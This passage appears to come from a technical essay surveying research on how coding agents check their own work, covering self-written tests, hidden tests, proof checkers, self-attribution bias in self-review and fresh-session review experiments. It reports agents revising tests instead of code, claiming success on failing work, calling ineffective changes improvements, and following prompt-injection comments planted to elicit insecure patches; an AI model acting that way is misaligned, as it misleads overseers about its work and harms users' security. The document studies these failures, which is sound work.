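Wang and colleagues distinguish between which requirements a test exercises and whether it expects the right answer. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion. Of these stages, 54.9% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 42.1% of stages where the checks covered only some of the criteria. The other 45% of fully covered stages failed, and most of those failures followed an earlier failed stage that the agent had not noticed.

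To exclude errors inherited from earlier stages, the researchers selected stages that were the first of their task or followed a passed stage. In 239 of these, the agent had covered every criterion and finished with its own tests passing, but the hidden tests for the new behaviour failed. The cause was wrong logic or a misread specification in 54.4% of the 239 (about 130 stages) and a missed case or partial implementation in 24.3% (about 58 stages). The remaining fifth failed for other reasons.

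The hidden tests appear to have been fair. In a random sample of 60 such stages, the first expectation that the code failed to meet always had support in the material the agent had. A current or earlier specification stated it explicitly in 34 stages, while it followed from the specifications in 12 and from the existing code in 14. These are the judgements of one person, the first author, who helped to build the benchmark, but the 34 explicit statements leave limited room for interpretation.

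In the simplest case, an agent gives a function the wrong name and normally uses the same wrong name in its own test, so the test passes. In 236 of the 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests for new behaviour, those tests could not compile with the agent's code, nearly always because of something the agent had done. Often a function was missing under its agreed name or had the wrong parameter types. Of the missing names, 44.1% appear in the specification for that stage and another 30.5% in an earlier one.

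A test can also have correct expected values but omit the input that would expose a bug. *VerifierBench* (2026) covers agents that write verifiers, programs that judge whether a solution to a task is acceptable. One verifier, written by an agent running on Qwen3.7 Plus, treated an omitted optional argument as empty, although the documentation gave it a default value. Every self-test with a valid solution supplied the argument, so the error never appeared. The paper uses "confirmatory self-testing" for tests that confirm a chosen solution without challenging its assumptions. Adding invalid solutions to the tests may not help, because a faulty verifier can reject a bad solution for the wrong reason.

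The right answer is particularly hard to know in advance for scientific programs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 249 failed submissions of code for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures behave under load. One of its six categories covers agents that relied on general properties of the result to check their code. A simulated beam can bend smoothly and in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In another case, the agent revised its tests but not its implementation. The revised tests passed, but the code failed three of five benchmark checks. Agents also changed code after their last test, so the passing result applied to an earlier version.

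### More tests, about the same number of fixes

Writing tests may still help an agent even if passing them is only weakly linked to success. Agents usually edit until their tests pass, so both good and bad work tends to end with passing tests. A test may have exposed three bugs along the way, but the final result wouldn't show that. Finding out whether the tests helped requires varying how many the agent writes.

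Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, looked at how often models wrote their own tests and how many issues they resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects that uses hidden tests. When the models could choose whether to write tests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83% of the issues and resolved 74.4% of them. GPT-5.2 did so for only 3 of the 500 issues and resolved 71.8% of the full set.

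The researchers then told two models to write at least one new test file and told two others to write none:

| Model | Instruction | Issues resolved before | Issues resolved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

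When instructed to write tests, GPT-5.2 wrote them for 322 issues where it had written none before. It resolved 27 issues it had previously failed, but failed 27 it had previously resolved. None of the four changes in the number of issues resolved is statistically significant. The two models that stopped writing tests lost 22 issues in 1,000 attempts between them, so writing tests may have a small benefit, but they also used far less text.

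The test files these agents wrote often printed more values than they checked. On the issues it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 25 print statements and about 5 assertions, which fail if a value differs from the expected one. The agent has to judge for itself whether a printed value is correct, and if it has misread the requirement, it will probably judge the value by that misreading.

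The experiment changed only the writing of new files. Agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the result doesn't apply to those. The models are also about a year old, and the issues are mostly smaller than the features in FeatureArc. I take the study as evidence against simply demanding more tests from the generator, not against testing.

### Continuous integration

Some evaluators don't use a model. The most common is continuous integration, in which a server automatically runs a project's test suite on every proposed change. The agent can't skip the run, limit it to selected tests, or misreport its outcome, so continuous integration addresses the false statements about test results described in the previous section.

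The repository's test suite still contains only the tests that people or agents have put into it. In the BOBA sample, there were 184 failures where the agent's last test run had passed and it claimed success. In 93 of them, that run was of the repository's own suite. The same code would presumably have passed that suite on a server too. Overall, the agents had run the repository's suite before 85% of the sampled failures and 80% of the successes, so running it did not indicate that the work was right.

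In one case from the study, an agent on GPT-5.6 was asked to add three decorators to a Python project called cleo. Decorators are labels that a programmer places above a function to change how the program treats it. Two of these, when used alone, had to register the function as a command, and the agent did this correctly. The next request, in a new conversation, was to make all three work together on one function. The agent saw in the project's history that the decorators were new and concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them so that the two decorators that had registered a function when used alone no longer did.

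All 41 of the project's visible tests for that part of the program passed, as did the hidden test for the new request, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed. Continuous integration can catch a broken requirement only if the repository has a test for it. It would have caught this mistake at once if somebody had added those two tests.

Existing tests are still a better choice than a script the agent writes itself. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing self-test in 893 runs by agents on the model Qwen3.6-27B. The patch passed the hidden tests in 72% of cases where the agent had run the file or module that holds those tests, compared with 60% where it had run only its own script. The agents may have found the right file more often on easier issues, which could explain some of the gap. Even when they ran the right file, 28% of the patches failed the hidden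 tests.

### Hidden tests

The generator has no control over hidden tests, so it cannot leave out a case or adjust an expected value to match its code. The BOBA paper estimates that running them costs about a tenth of a cent per check in computing time. That excludes the cost of writing the tests, which is the main obstacle. Both benchmarks took their tests from the history of features that developers had already built. A team building something new has no such history, so a person or another model has to write the tests from the specification.

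Hidden tests can go beyond the specification. When Wang and colleagues screened 100 candidate tasks, they rejected five because the tests for the whole feature required behaviour that no specification mentioned. In BOBA, an AI judge attributed 795 of 4,787 failed requests to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. If the judge was right, faulty tests caused about one in six of the failures.

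Hidden tests can also cover too little. Of the 273 FeatureArc runs that passed the hidden tests for their last stage, 69 failed the test of the whole feature. In 38.5% of the first failures in a BOBA chain, the code broke only earlier behaviour, so it would have passed a hidden test that covered only the new request.

Learning that a hidden test failed helps the generator even when it learns little else about the test. When the BOBA researchers told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair each failed request, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. In a separate test with two models, one round of feedback that named the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds that reported only failure. But the more the generator learns about the tests, the more easily it can write code that satisfies only those tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?*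 (Sion and April, 2026) proposes giving the generator the input that caused the failure, the resulting behaviour and the violated requirement, but not the test code.

### Proof checkers

A test tries particular inputs, whereas a formal proof can cover every possible input. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a language model can write one without anybody having to trust its judgement.

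In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, as described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs apply to the compiled code that a processor runs. They total about 180 million lines for a checker called Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

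According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specific entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs don't establish that the library's output is correct. For example, an image library that turned every photograph upside down could meet the same standard.

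According to OpenNET, an automatic process converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the code met them. Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it breaks. This division of work is sensible because the model that wrote the proofs did not choose what to prove. But it works for crashes partly because almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash.

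Somebody has to write a formal specification for behaviour that is particular to one program. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard, RFC 1950. Few features come with a document that precise. If the formal specification gives the shop's rule as "$50 or more", the checker will accept a valid proof that the code gives free shipping on an order of exactly $50, even if the shop meant "more than $50".

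### What a fresh evaluator might add

In FeatureArc, agents checked their own work, and hidden tests then scored it. The results show that an agent's own passing tests are weak evidence that its code is correct. The study did not test whether another model, or the same model in a fresh session, would have caught the errors.

Simply asking a model whether code is correct may not be enough. BOBA asked ten models to accept or reject finished implementations, half of which were wrong, without saying who had written them. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted most of the wrong code, and the other three rejected about half of the correct code.

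Sion and April instead had the evaluator write tests. An agent on Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, and tested them. The same model, in a fresh session, then wrote tests from the specification alone and added more after reading the code. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average over five runs, and the fresh session's tests caught 95.4%. The builder had usually handled the missed behaviour correctly in its own code but had not tested it. The two sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults.

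A verifier on GPT-5.5 caught 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests. Because only one pair of models was compared, it is unclear whether the change of provider or a difference in ability was responsible. The fresh sessions also found gaps in the specification that the builder never raised, such as whether "case-insensitive" applies to letters outside the English alphabet.

Independent testing also introduced errors. The researchers' test program ran some tests incorrectly, which made 282 valid tests fail on every version of the code. After the runs, they discovered the defect and found that a builder had rejected the failures and correctly explained the cause. Even with the defect corrected, blocking every release with a failing test would have stopped a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

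The builder's own code passed every hidden test in this experiment, so all the faults were planted. The results show that a fresh session can write more thorough tests from a precise specification, but not whether it would catch errors made by a generator that had misread the specification.

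## The same patch, rated as one's own and as a stranger's

In a same-session review, the patch is already in the conversation as something the model wrote. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this alone changes the verdict. Models rated the same patch twice, once in the conversation that produced it and once in a new conversation where it came from the user. Ratings tended to be higher in the original conversation, especially for patches that were wrong. The paper calls this self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

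Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic and two at MATS, a research training programme. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Some of their experiments involve emails or ethical dilemmas, but the code experiments are the most relevant to coding agents.

### Three places for one patch

The team took Python issues from SWE-bench and kept those that an older, weaker model had failed to solve, which made plausible but wrong patches more likely. The model under test received the issue and the relevant files and wrote a patch in a single attempt. The team then ran the project's tests to determine whether the patch worked.

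The researchers asked for a rating in three formats:

| Format | Where the patch is | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | In the model's reply, just before the rating | Write a patch for this issue, then rate "your patch" |
| Next turn | In the model's previous message | Rate "the above patch" |
| New context | In the user's message, as "a proposed code patch" | Rate the patch |

All three prompts use a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 or 2 means the patch is fundamentally wrong and 9 or 10 means it should pass every test. None includes test results, so the model has to judge the patch by reading it.

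For the next-turn format, the researchers inserted a recorded patch into the conversation as if the model had just written it. They could then show the model exactly the same text in a new context and compare the ratings patch by patch:

$$\Delta(i) = r_{\text{self}}(i) - r_{\text{base}}(i)$$

Here $r_{\text{self}}(i)$ is the rating of patch $i$ in the model's own conversation and $r_{\text{base}}(i)$ is its rating in the new context. If a model gives a patch 8 in its own conversation and 5 in the new context, $\Delta$ is 3. Other wordings for the new context, such as "judge this fairly", made little difference.

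### How well the ratings separate good patches from bad

A rater that gives every patch two extra points is generous but still useful, because a developer can raise the bar by two points. The ratings become less useful when bad patches gain more than good ones. AUROC, which Advani used to score judges of customer-service conversations, measures this. Here it is the chance that a random passing patch outscores a random failing one, with ties counting as half:

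$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

Suppose three passing patches get ratings of 9, 8 and 6, and two failing patches get 7 and 3. The passing patch has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Adding a point to all five ratings would not change it. But adding two points to only the failing patches would raise them to 9 and 5. The passing patch would then have the higher rating in three pairs and tie in one, so AUROC would drop to about 0.58, which is not much better than guessing.

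In the experiment, AUROC was 0.99 in the new context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. The rater therefore misordered about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100, respectively, counting each tie as half an error.

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these values. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater, but according to the caption of the figure it cites, GPT-5 wrote and rated the code, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison. The caption is more specific, so the 0.92 and 0.89 are probably GPT-5's, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Either way, the three values come from a model rating its own patches, so the comparison between formats still holds.

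The 0.99 is surprisingly high, since the models that had to accept or reject finished code in BOBA did little better than guessing. A model that accepts nearly everything can still rank good code above bad, but this difference between the two measures may not explain the whole gap. A reader of the team's forum post, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, was puzzled that average ratings differed so little between strong and weak models' patches. Developers should probably not expect 0.99 on their own projects, even from a fresh session, and the drop between formats is the more informative result.

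### Approving an insecure patch

In a second code experiment, the team planted comments in the project files that looked like notes from a maintainer and encouraged unsafe practices, such as building database queries in a way that lets an attacker insert commands. Planting instructions in material a model will read is called prompt injection. The team kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted advice, so every patch they used contained a security flaw.

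The model then rated how risky its patch was and decided whether to approve the pull request. In one setting, it was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the model approved insecure patches, since an increase from 2% to 10% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

Approvals rose most in the next-turn format, but AUROC in the first experiment fell most in the same-turn format, so neither format is clearly safer. Developers create the next-turn format when they wait for the agent to finish and then type "is this safe to merge?"

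### What triggers the bias

Ratings of failing patches, which a reviewer is supposed to stop, rose more than ratings of passing ones. Part of the reason may be the scale, because a patch already rated 9 can gain only one point.

Telling the model that it wrote the code had little effect on its risk ratings. In the new context, the researchers told the model that the insecure patch was its own, told it that another model had written it, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these three conditions. They fell much further when the patch was in the model's own turn. The researchers varied the labels only in the new context, so the result doesn't show whether a developer could reduce the bias in the original conversation by attributing the code to somebody else.

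Labels can matter somewhat more in other tasks. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list and rate the selections from 1 to 7. All ten rated a selection higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, by about 0.4 points on average, regardless of its actual source. That difference is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point on Khullar and colleagues' ten-point scale is about 5%, so the label seems to have a small effect in both studies. Khullar and colleagues found a much larger effect from the patch's position in the conversation.

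The researchers varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget when it rated insecure code and found that longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, but not consistently. They suggest that longer reasoning can help because it makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the patch.

The researchers tested many pairs of models and found that placing a patch in the rater's own turn raised its rating mainly when the rater had written it. If the new-context prompt merely invited harsher ratings, another model's patch should have gained just as much from the move, so the prompt's wording alone can't explain the bias.

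The bias therefore seems to occur only when the code is the model's own and the conversation presents it that way. Khullar and colleagues infer that the model recognises its code in some way, but it probably can't identify that code when asked. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models solutions to programming problems, one at a time, and asked each model whether it had written them. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on their own code and on others' code, was between 49% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 never claimed authorship in 1,668 attempts.

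When the models were asked to pick their own solution from a pair, most of them tended to choose the longer one. Yet a simple trained classifier could still identify GPT-5's code in at least 93% of pairs after the researchers had removed comments and standardised names. The code therefore contains information about its author, which could influence a model even if the model can't report it. A model might also be more inclined to stay consistent with earlier text that resembles what it would have written. Neither study tests these explanations, and Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

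### Why stored examples overrate an evaluator

A team usually tests a model on stored examples with known answers before using it as a reviewer. People or other models often wrote those examples, and since the bias is weak on other authors' code, the test can miss the bias.

Suppose a team wants to block 95% of failing patches. It collects 200 patches from various sources, inserts each into a conversation and asks the model to rate it in the next turn. Rejecting everything below 7 meets that target. The team then lets its agent rate its own work in the same format. If the agent's failing patches gain two points, those that would have scored 5 or 6 get through. The prompt, model and cut-off are the same as in the test, so the team has no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

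The published numbers follow this pattern. On another model's code, AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and the next-turn format, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 on the rater's own code. If the figure caption is right about the models, this comparison also changes the rater, from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4, so it doesn't isolate the effect of whose code is rated. The experiments on pairs of models are better evidence because they compare formats for each combination of writer and rater. The pattern has exceptions, since some models also showed the bias on other authors' code when they rated its security.

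A team can avoid the problem by testing the evaluator on code the same model has just written, in the format used in practice. It can also move the patch to a new context, which Khullar and colleagues describe as a relatively easy fix. Developers don't always do this, partly because a follow-up question is cheaper. The provider can reuse the processing it has already done on the conversation, whereas it has to process a new context from the beginning.

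### Preferring one's own output

Self-attribution bias is easily confused with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output over somebody else's. Studies of self-preference compare two different texts, whereas Khullar and colleagues compare two ratings of the same patch.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) measured how strongly models favoured their own summaries of articles. If GPT-4 gave a summary by Claude 2 a score of 2.0 and its own summary of the same article 3.0, the normalised score for Claude's summary was 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. A score of 0.5 would mean no preference. All three models in the study showed the strongest self-preference when the other summary was written by a person. Self-preference also grew when the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better.

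A strong model may prefer its own output because that output really is better. According to Chae and colleagues, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) argues that this explains much of the self-preference of stronger models. In their own experiment, Kimi K2.6 gave its own story selections an average of 4.88 and other models' selections 3.79, the largest gap of the ten models. But nearly every other model also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the raters, and excluded two models that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was close to zero.

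Uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may be partly guessing when it compares two answers, and it may guess much the same way whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a 2026 conference paper, compares a model's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's answers. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant after this check, but those examples accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference.

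The objection about quality doesn't apply to self-attribution bias, because the patch is the same in both formats and only its place in the conversation changes. If GPT-5 rates its patch highly because the patch is excellent, it should rate it highly in a new context too.

Self-preference could still affect a reviewer in a fresh session, since the reviewer may share the generator's taste. The evidence for code is mixed:

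- Barkhordar and Thapa asked models to choose the better of two solutions without naming the authors. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured its own code. It chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a taste for documented code, and the preference disappeared once the researchers had removed comments and standardised names.
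- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger effect when models graded solutions to programming problems against a list of criteria. Its measure is a ratio that exceeds 1 when a judge favours itself, and it reached 1.88 for solutions that the judge recognised as its own.
- In *Self-Attribution Bias*, the forum post, the team reports that models rating patches in a new context were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models'.

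The last result is the most relevant to reviewing patches. It suggests that a new context can remove most of the leniency even when the same model does the review, though the ratings don't show whether that model would notice errors caused by gaps in its knowledge.

### Correcting one's own errors

Researchers studied self-correction before coding agents became common. In 2023, Self-Refine had one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it. Huang and colleagues then showed that without outside feedback, models failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way and sometimes made them worse, as Park and Choi (2026) recount in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*. This finding concerns the final answer, which a model may fail to improve because it rates its first attempt too highly or because it lacks the knowledge to do better.

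Newer models, which reason at length before answering, do correct some of their own mistakes. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), they often catch a wrong step within the next few steps and are then more likely to reach the right answer. They are worse at checking a finished solution, and most such checks restate the original answer, whether or not it is right. A coding agent that reviews its patch after declaring it finished is doing something closer to this second kind of check.

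Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate ignorance from a failure to use knowledge. Tsui took a problem with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and placed the error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. If a model corrects the user but lets the same error stand in its own reply, it evidently knew enough to correct it. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot:

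$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time in the user's case and 28% of the time in its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open-source models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller one, at 41.4%.

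Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot largely to training data. The conversations used to train ordinary chat models rarely show a speaker noticing and correcting a mistake, while the data for reasoning models contain many such corrections.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar gap when they explicitly told models to check the reasoning. They either left a false claim in the model's reasoning or repeated it word for word as a user message, tool output or a saved note. Repeating the claim raised the share of cases in which the model explicitly rejected it by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 model-task combinations. But repeating the claim also shows the model exactly what to check, which a developer can't do without knowing where the bug is.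 Models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so repeating the claim mostly made them report more errors rather than get more answers right.

These results partly conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues. In both studies of self-correction, the researchers planted errors that the models had not made, yet the position of the error mattered a great deal. In the code experiments, the effect of position mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Tsui let the model continue without asking it to check anything, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. A false sum is also much simpler than a patch. No published experiment appears to have tried both setups on the same models.

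Tsui's results on natural errors give less reason to expect a fresh session to solve the problem. When models saw their own real mistakes presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many of the mistakes they missed may reflect gaps in knowledge, which a new conversation can't fill. These mistakes were in mathematics and factual answers, and the rate for code could be quite different.

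A new context also can't provide evidence that isn't in the artifact. Park and Choi had an agent make repeated changes to improve a product for simulated users. The agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, but 56% of them had no effect or made the result worse. When a strong judge read the changes critically, 44% of those it accepted had still made things worse. On a task where the artifact showed whether the work had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false improvements. The experiment was a small pilot, but it shows that even a sceptical reader can't tell from the code alone how users will respond.

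### Older models and short conversations

The conversations in the code experiments were much simpler than a working session with an agent. The model wrote a patch in one step and then rated it, without having run tests, received complaints or changed its plan. Khullar and colleagues say they did not study long multi-turn sessions, or sessions where the harness had replaced older messages with a summary. A long session could strengthen the bias, because the model would have to contradict more of its earlier statements, or weaken it, because a failing test in the log is hard to ignore.

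The same-turn format also didn't perfectly imitate a real conversation, because its patches came from runs in which nobody had asked the model for a rating. The team thinks this may have made the measured bias smaller than it would be in practice.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and no direct repetition of the experiment on 2026 models appears to have been published. The two nearest newer studies changed what the prompt said about the author, which had little effect in the code experiments. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Claude Opus 4.6 rated transcripts less than 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when told that Claude had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier model, showed more favouritism. Chae and colleagues did find an effect of authorship labels in 2026 models, including Claude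 Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To find out whether current models still overrate their own patches, researchers would have to put the same patch in the model's own turn and in a new context, as Khullar and colleagues did.

The experiments also measured only ratings and approvals, but a reviewer has to find the defect too. A stricter score doesn't help the developer much without a correct explanation. Song's experiment addresses whether a fresh session finds more planted defects.

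## Reviewing in a fresh session: an experiment and its correction

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song counted the planted errors that reviewers found instead of asking them for a rating. The first version, from March 2026, reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives tested. Song later audited the session records and published a corrected version, in which only one of those advantages remains.

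### The protocol and the test

Cross-Context Review has four steps. A user and a model produce an artifact in one session. The user exports the artifact without the conversation. In a new session, a model reviews the artifact with only a standard prompt to guide it. The user then takes the findings to the original session, or to another new one, where a model corrects the artifact. The prompt lists five things to check: whether the facts are right, whether the artifact contradicts itself, whether it would work in its real environment, whether a reader could misunderstand it, and whether anything is missing.

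For the test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the model planted five errors in each artifact, one for each question in the prompt, for a total of 150. One error was in a function that counts business days. Python numbers the days of the week from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and the function excluded only day 6, so it counted Saturdays as working days.

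The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. The corrected scores below leave out one run of 30 reviews.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single same-session review | The whole conversation, including the request and the artifact | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
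| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second same-session review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The artifact-only reviewer has the highest F1 because fewer of its findings failed to match a planted error. Its recall is about a point below that of the single same-session review. The reviewers missed between 72% and 78% of the planted errors, and even on the code artifacts, where the artifact-only reviewer did best, its recall was only 36.7%. A clean report from any of these reviewers would have been poor evidence that an artifact was sound.

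### What the correction changed

In the first version, the single same-session review had an F1 of 24.6%, four points behind the fresh session, with p = 0.008. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of review were really equally good.) Song calculated it from the first of the three runs alone, but wrote that the ranking held in all three. The scores for each run, which Song published later, show otherwise:

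| F1 by run | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Single same-session review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| Fresh session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second same-session review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The artifact-only reviewer ranked first only in run 1. In run 3, it ranked last of the three conditions that remain after the exclusion.

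Song excluded the third same-session run because nobody can now establish where its findings came from. All 360 reviews ran inside Claude Code, and the session that launched them copied their results into structured files without keeping the raw output. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. In the excluded run, 92% of the descriptions of findings also appear word for word in the script that wrote the files, so they may not be a reviewer's unedited output. Song treats the other same-model records as unverified.

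The excluded run happened to be the worst for same-session review. Without it, that condition's average rose to 27.1%, only 1.5 points behind the fresh session. Song also stopped relying on run 1 and averaged all the usable runs for each artifact before comparing conditions. On this test, the fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review was no longer significant (p = 0.26), but its advantage over a second review in the same session still was (p = 0.004).

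The original claim also failed for a reason besides the exclusion. In the follow-up with other models, Song adjusted for the nine comparisons in that study, since one of nine is fairly likely to look significant by chance. After that adjustment, neither the gap to a single same-session review nor the gap to the fresh session with the request was significant, even with the doubtful run included.

Even the surviving result depends heavily on run 1, where the fresh session led the second look by 18.5 points. It led by 2.5 in run 2 and trailed by 0.2 in run 3. With only 30 artifacts, and scores that moved by more than 13 points between runs, the test could easily have missed a real advantage of a few points, so p = 0.26 does not show that fresh and same-session reviews are equally good.

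### Two changes at once

The reviewer with only the artifact lacked both the earlier conversation and the user's request, so a comparison with same-session review can't show which absence made a difference.

The fresh session with the request allows a somewhat better comparison, because both it and the same-session reviewer could read what the user had asked for. If the conversation biases the reviewer, the fresh session should have scored higher, but it scored 3.3 points lower. This comparison also has confounds, since the fresh reviewer worked as a subagent with a differently worded prompt, but it doesn't support the idea that the conversation was making the reviews worse.

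Using planted errors may also have understated how much the original conversation harms review. A generator that misreads a requirement will usually justify its choice using that misreading, and a reviewer in the same session then reads the justification. Here the errors were added afterwards, in other sessions, so the original conversation presumably contained no argument for them. Self-attribution bias also applies mostly to code the model actually wrote. An experiment on the generator's own mistakes could give a different result.

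The scoring adds more uncertainty. A program compared each finding with the list of planted errors and awarded 3 points for naming the right line, up to 4 for shared keywords and 1 for the right type of error. Two points were enough for a match, so a reviewer who complained about a variable name on the right line would have got credit for finding the bug. Song did not check the matches by hand, and no second person checked the list of errors.

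In run 1, 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews were in English but the error descriptions were in Korean, so the keyword part of the score may have undervalued the English reviews. In the first version, Song suggested that reviewing in English might have helped the model reason. Nobody has measured either effect.

These results come from one author and one reviewing model, and two thirds of the artifacts are not code. Using a fresh session is reasonable because it takes little effort, but this experiment doesn't show that it finds more bugs than asking for a review in the original conversation.

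### Asking the reviewer to look again

In the first version, Song used the second same-session review to explain the result. Song argued that if two reviews in the same session were no better than one, the fresh session must have helped because of the separation, not because the model had reviewed the work again.

The prompt for the second look weakens this argument. Song's script told the model to verify the artifact again, "focusing especially on parts you did not point out before." A model that follows this instruction may leave out the errors it has already reported and search for more doubtful ones. That could lower its recall if only the second list counts, and its precision in any case. The only significant result in the corrected paper therefore compares a reviewer that could report anything with one that had instructions to look elsewhere. (The script shows the intended prompts.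 No record shows which prompts the sessions actually received.)

With the prompt for repeated review in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, the model also has to look for what it missed, but it returns one complete list of the valid findings from the previous round, the new ones and any corrections.

Running the second review in another fresh session doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) reused the 30 artifacts and compared a single fresh review with several kinds of two-round review. The single review scored an F1 of 37.6%. F1 fell to 30.3% when a new session did the second round and could see questions from the first round and the answers to them. Recall rose from 53% to 61%, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per artifact. On average, the second round found 0.37 additional planted errors and raised 3.24 additional false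 alarms. In the pilot, some reviewers had started criticising the answers instead of the artifact.

Pooling the findings of two separate fresh reviews did worst, at 26.3%, partly because Song's formula counts a repeated finding against precision. The pair therefore lost points whenever both reviewers reported the same error. Song also tried a majority vote, which kept only findings that at least two of three fresh reviews had made. Its F1 was 39.3%, the highest in the study, but only 1.7 points above a single review at three times the cost.

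The single fresh review scored 28.6% in the original experiment and 37.6% in the later one, on the same artifacts with the same model. Song attributes the rise to an improved matching program. But the reviews also listed 9.3 findings per artifact, up from 4.5, which a better matching program can't explain. The nine-point difference between two studies of the same condition is six times the gap between fresh and same-session review that remained after the correction.

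### Reviewers who can read the author's log

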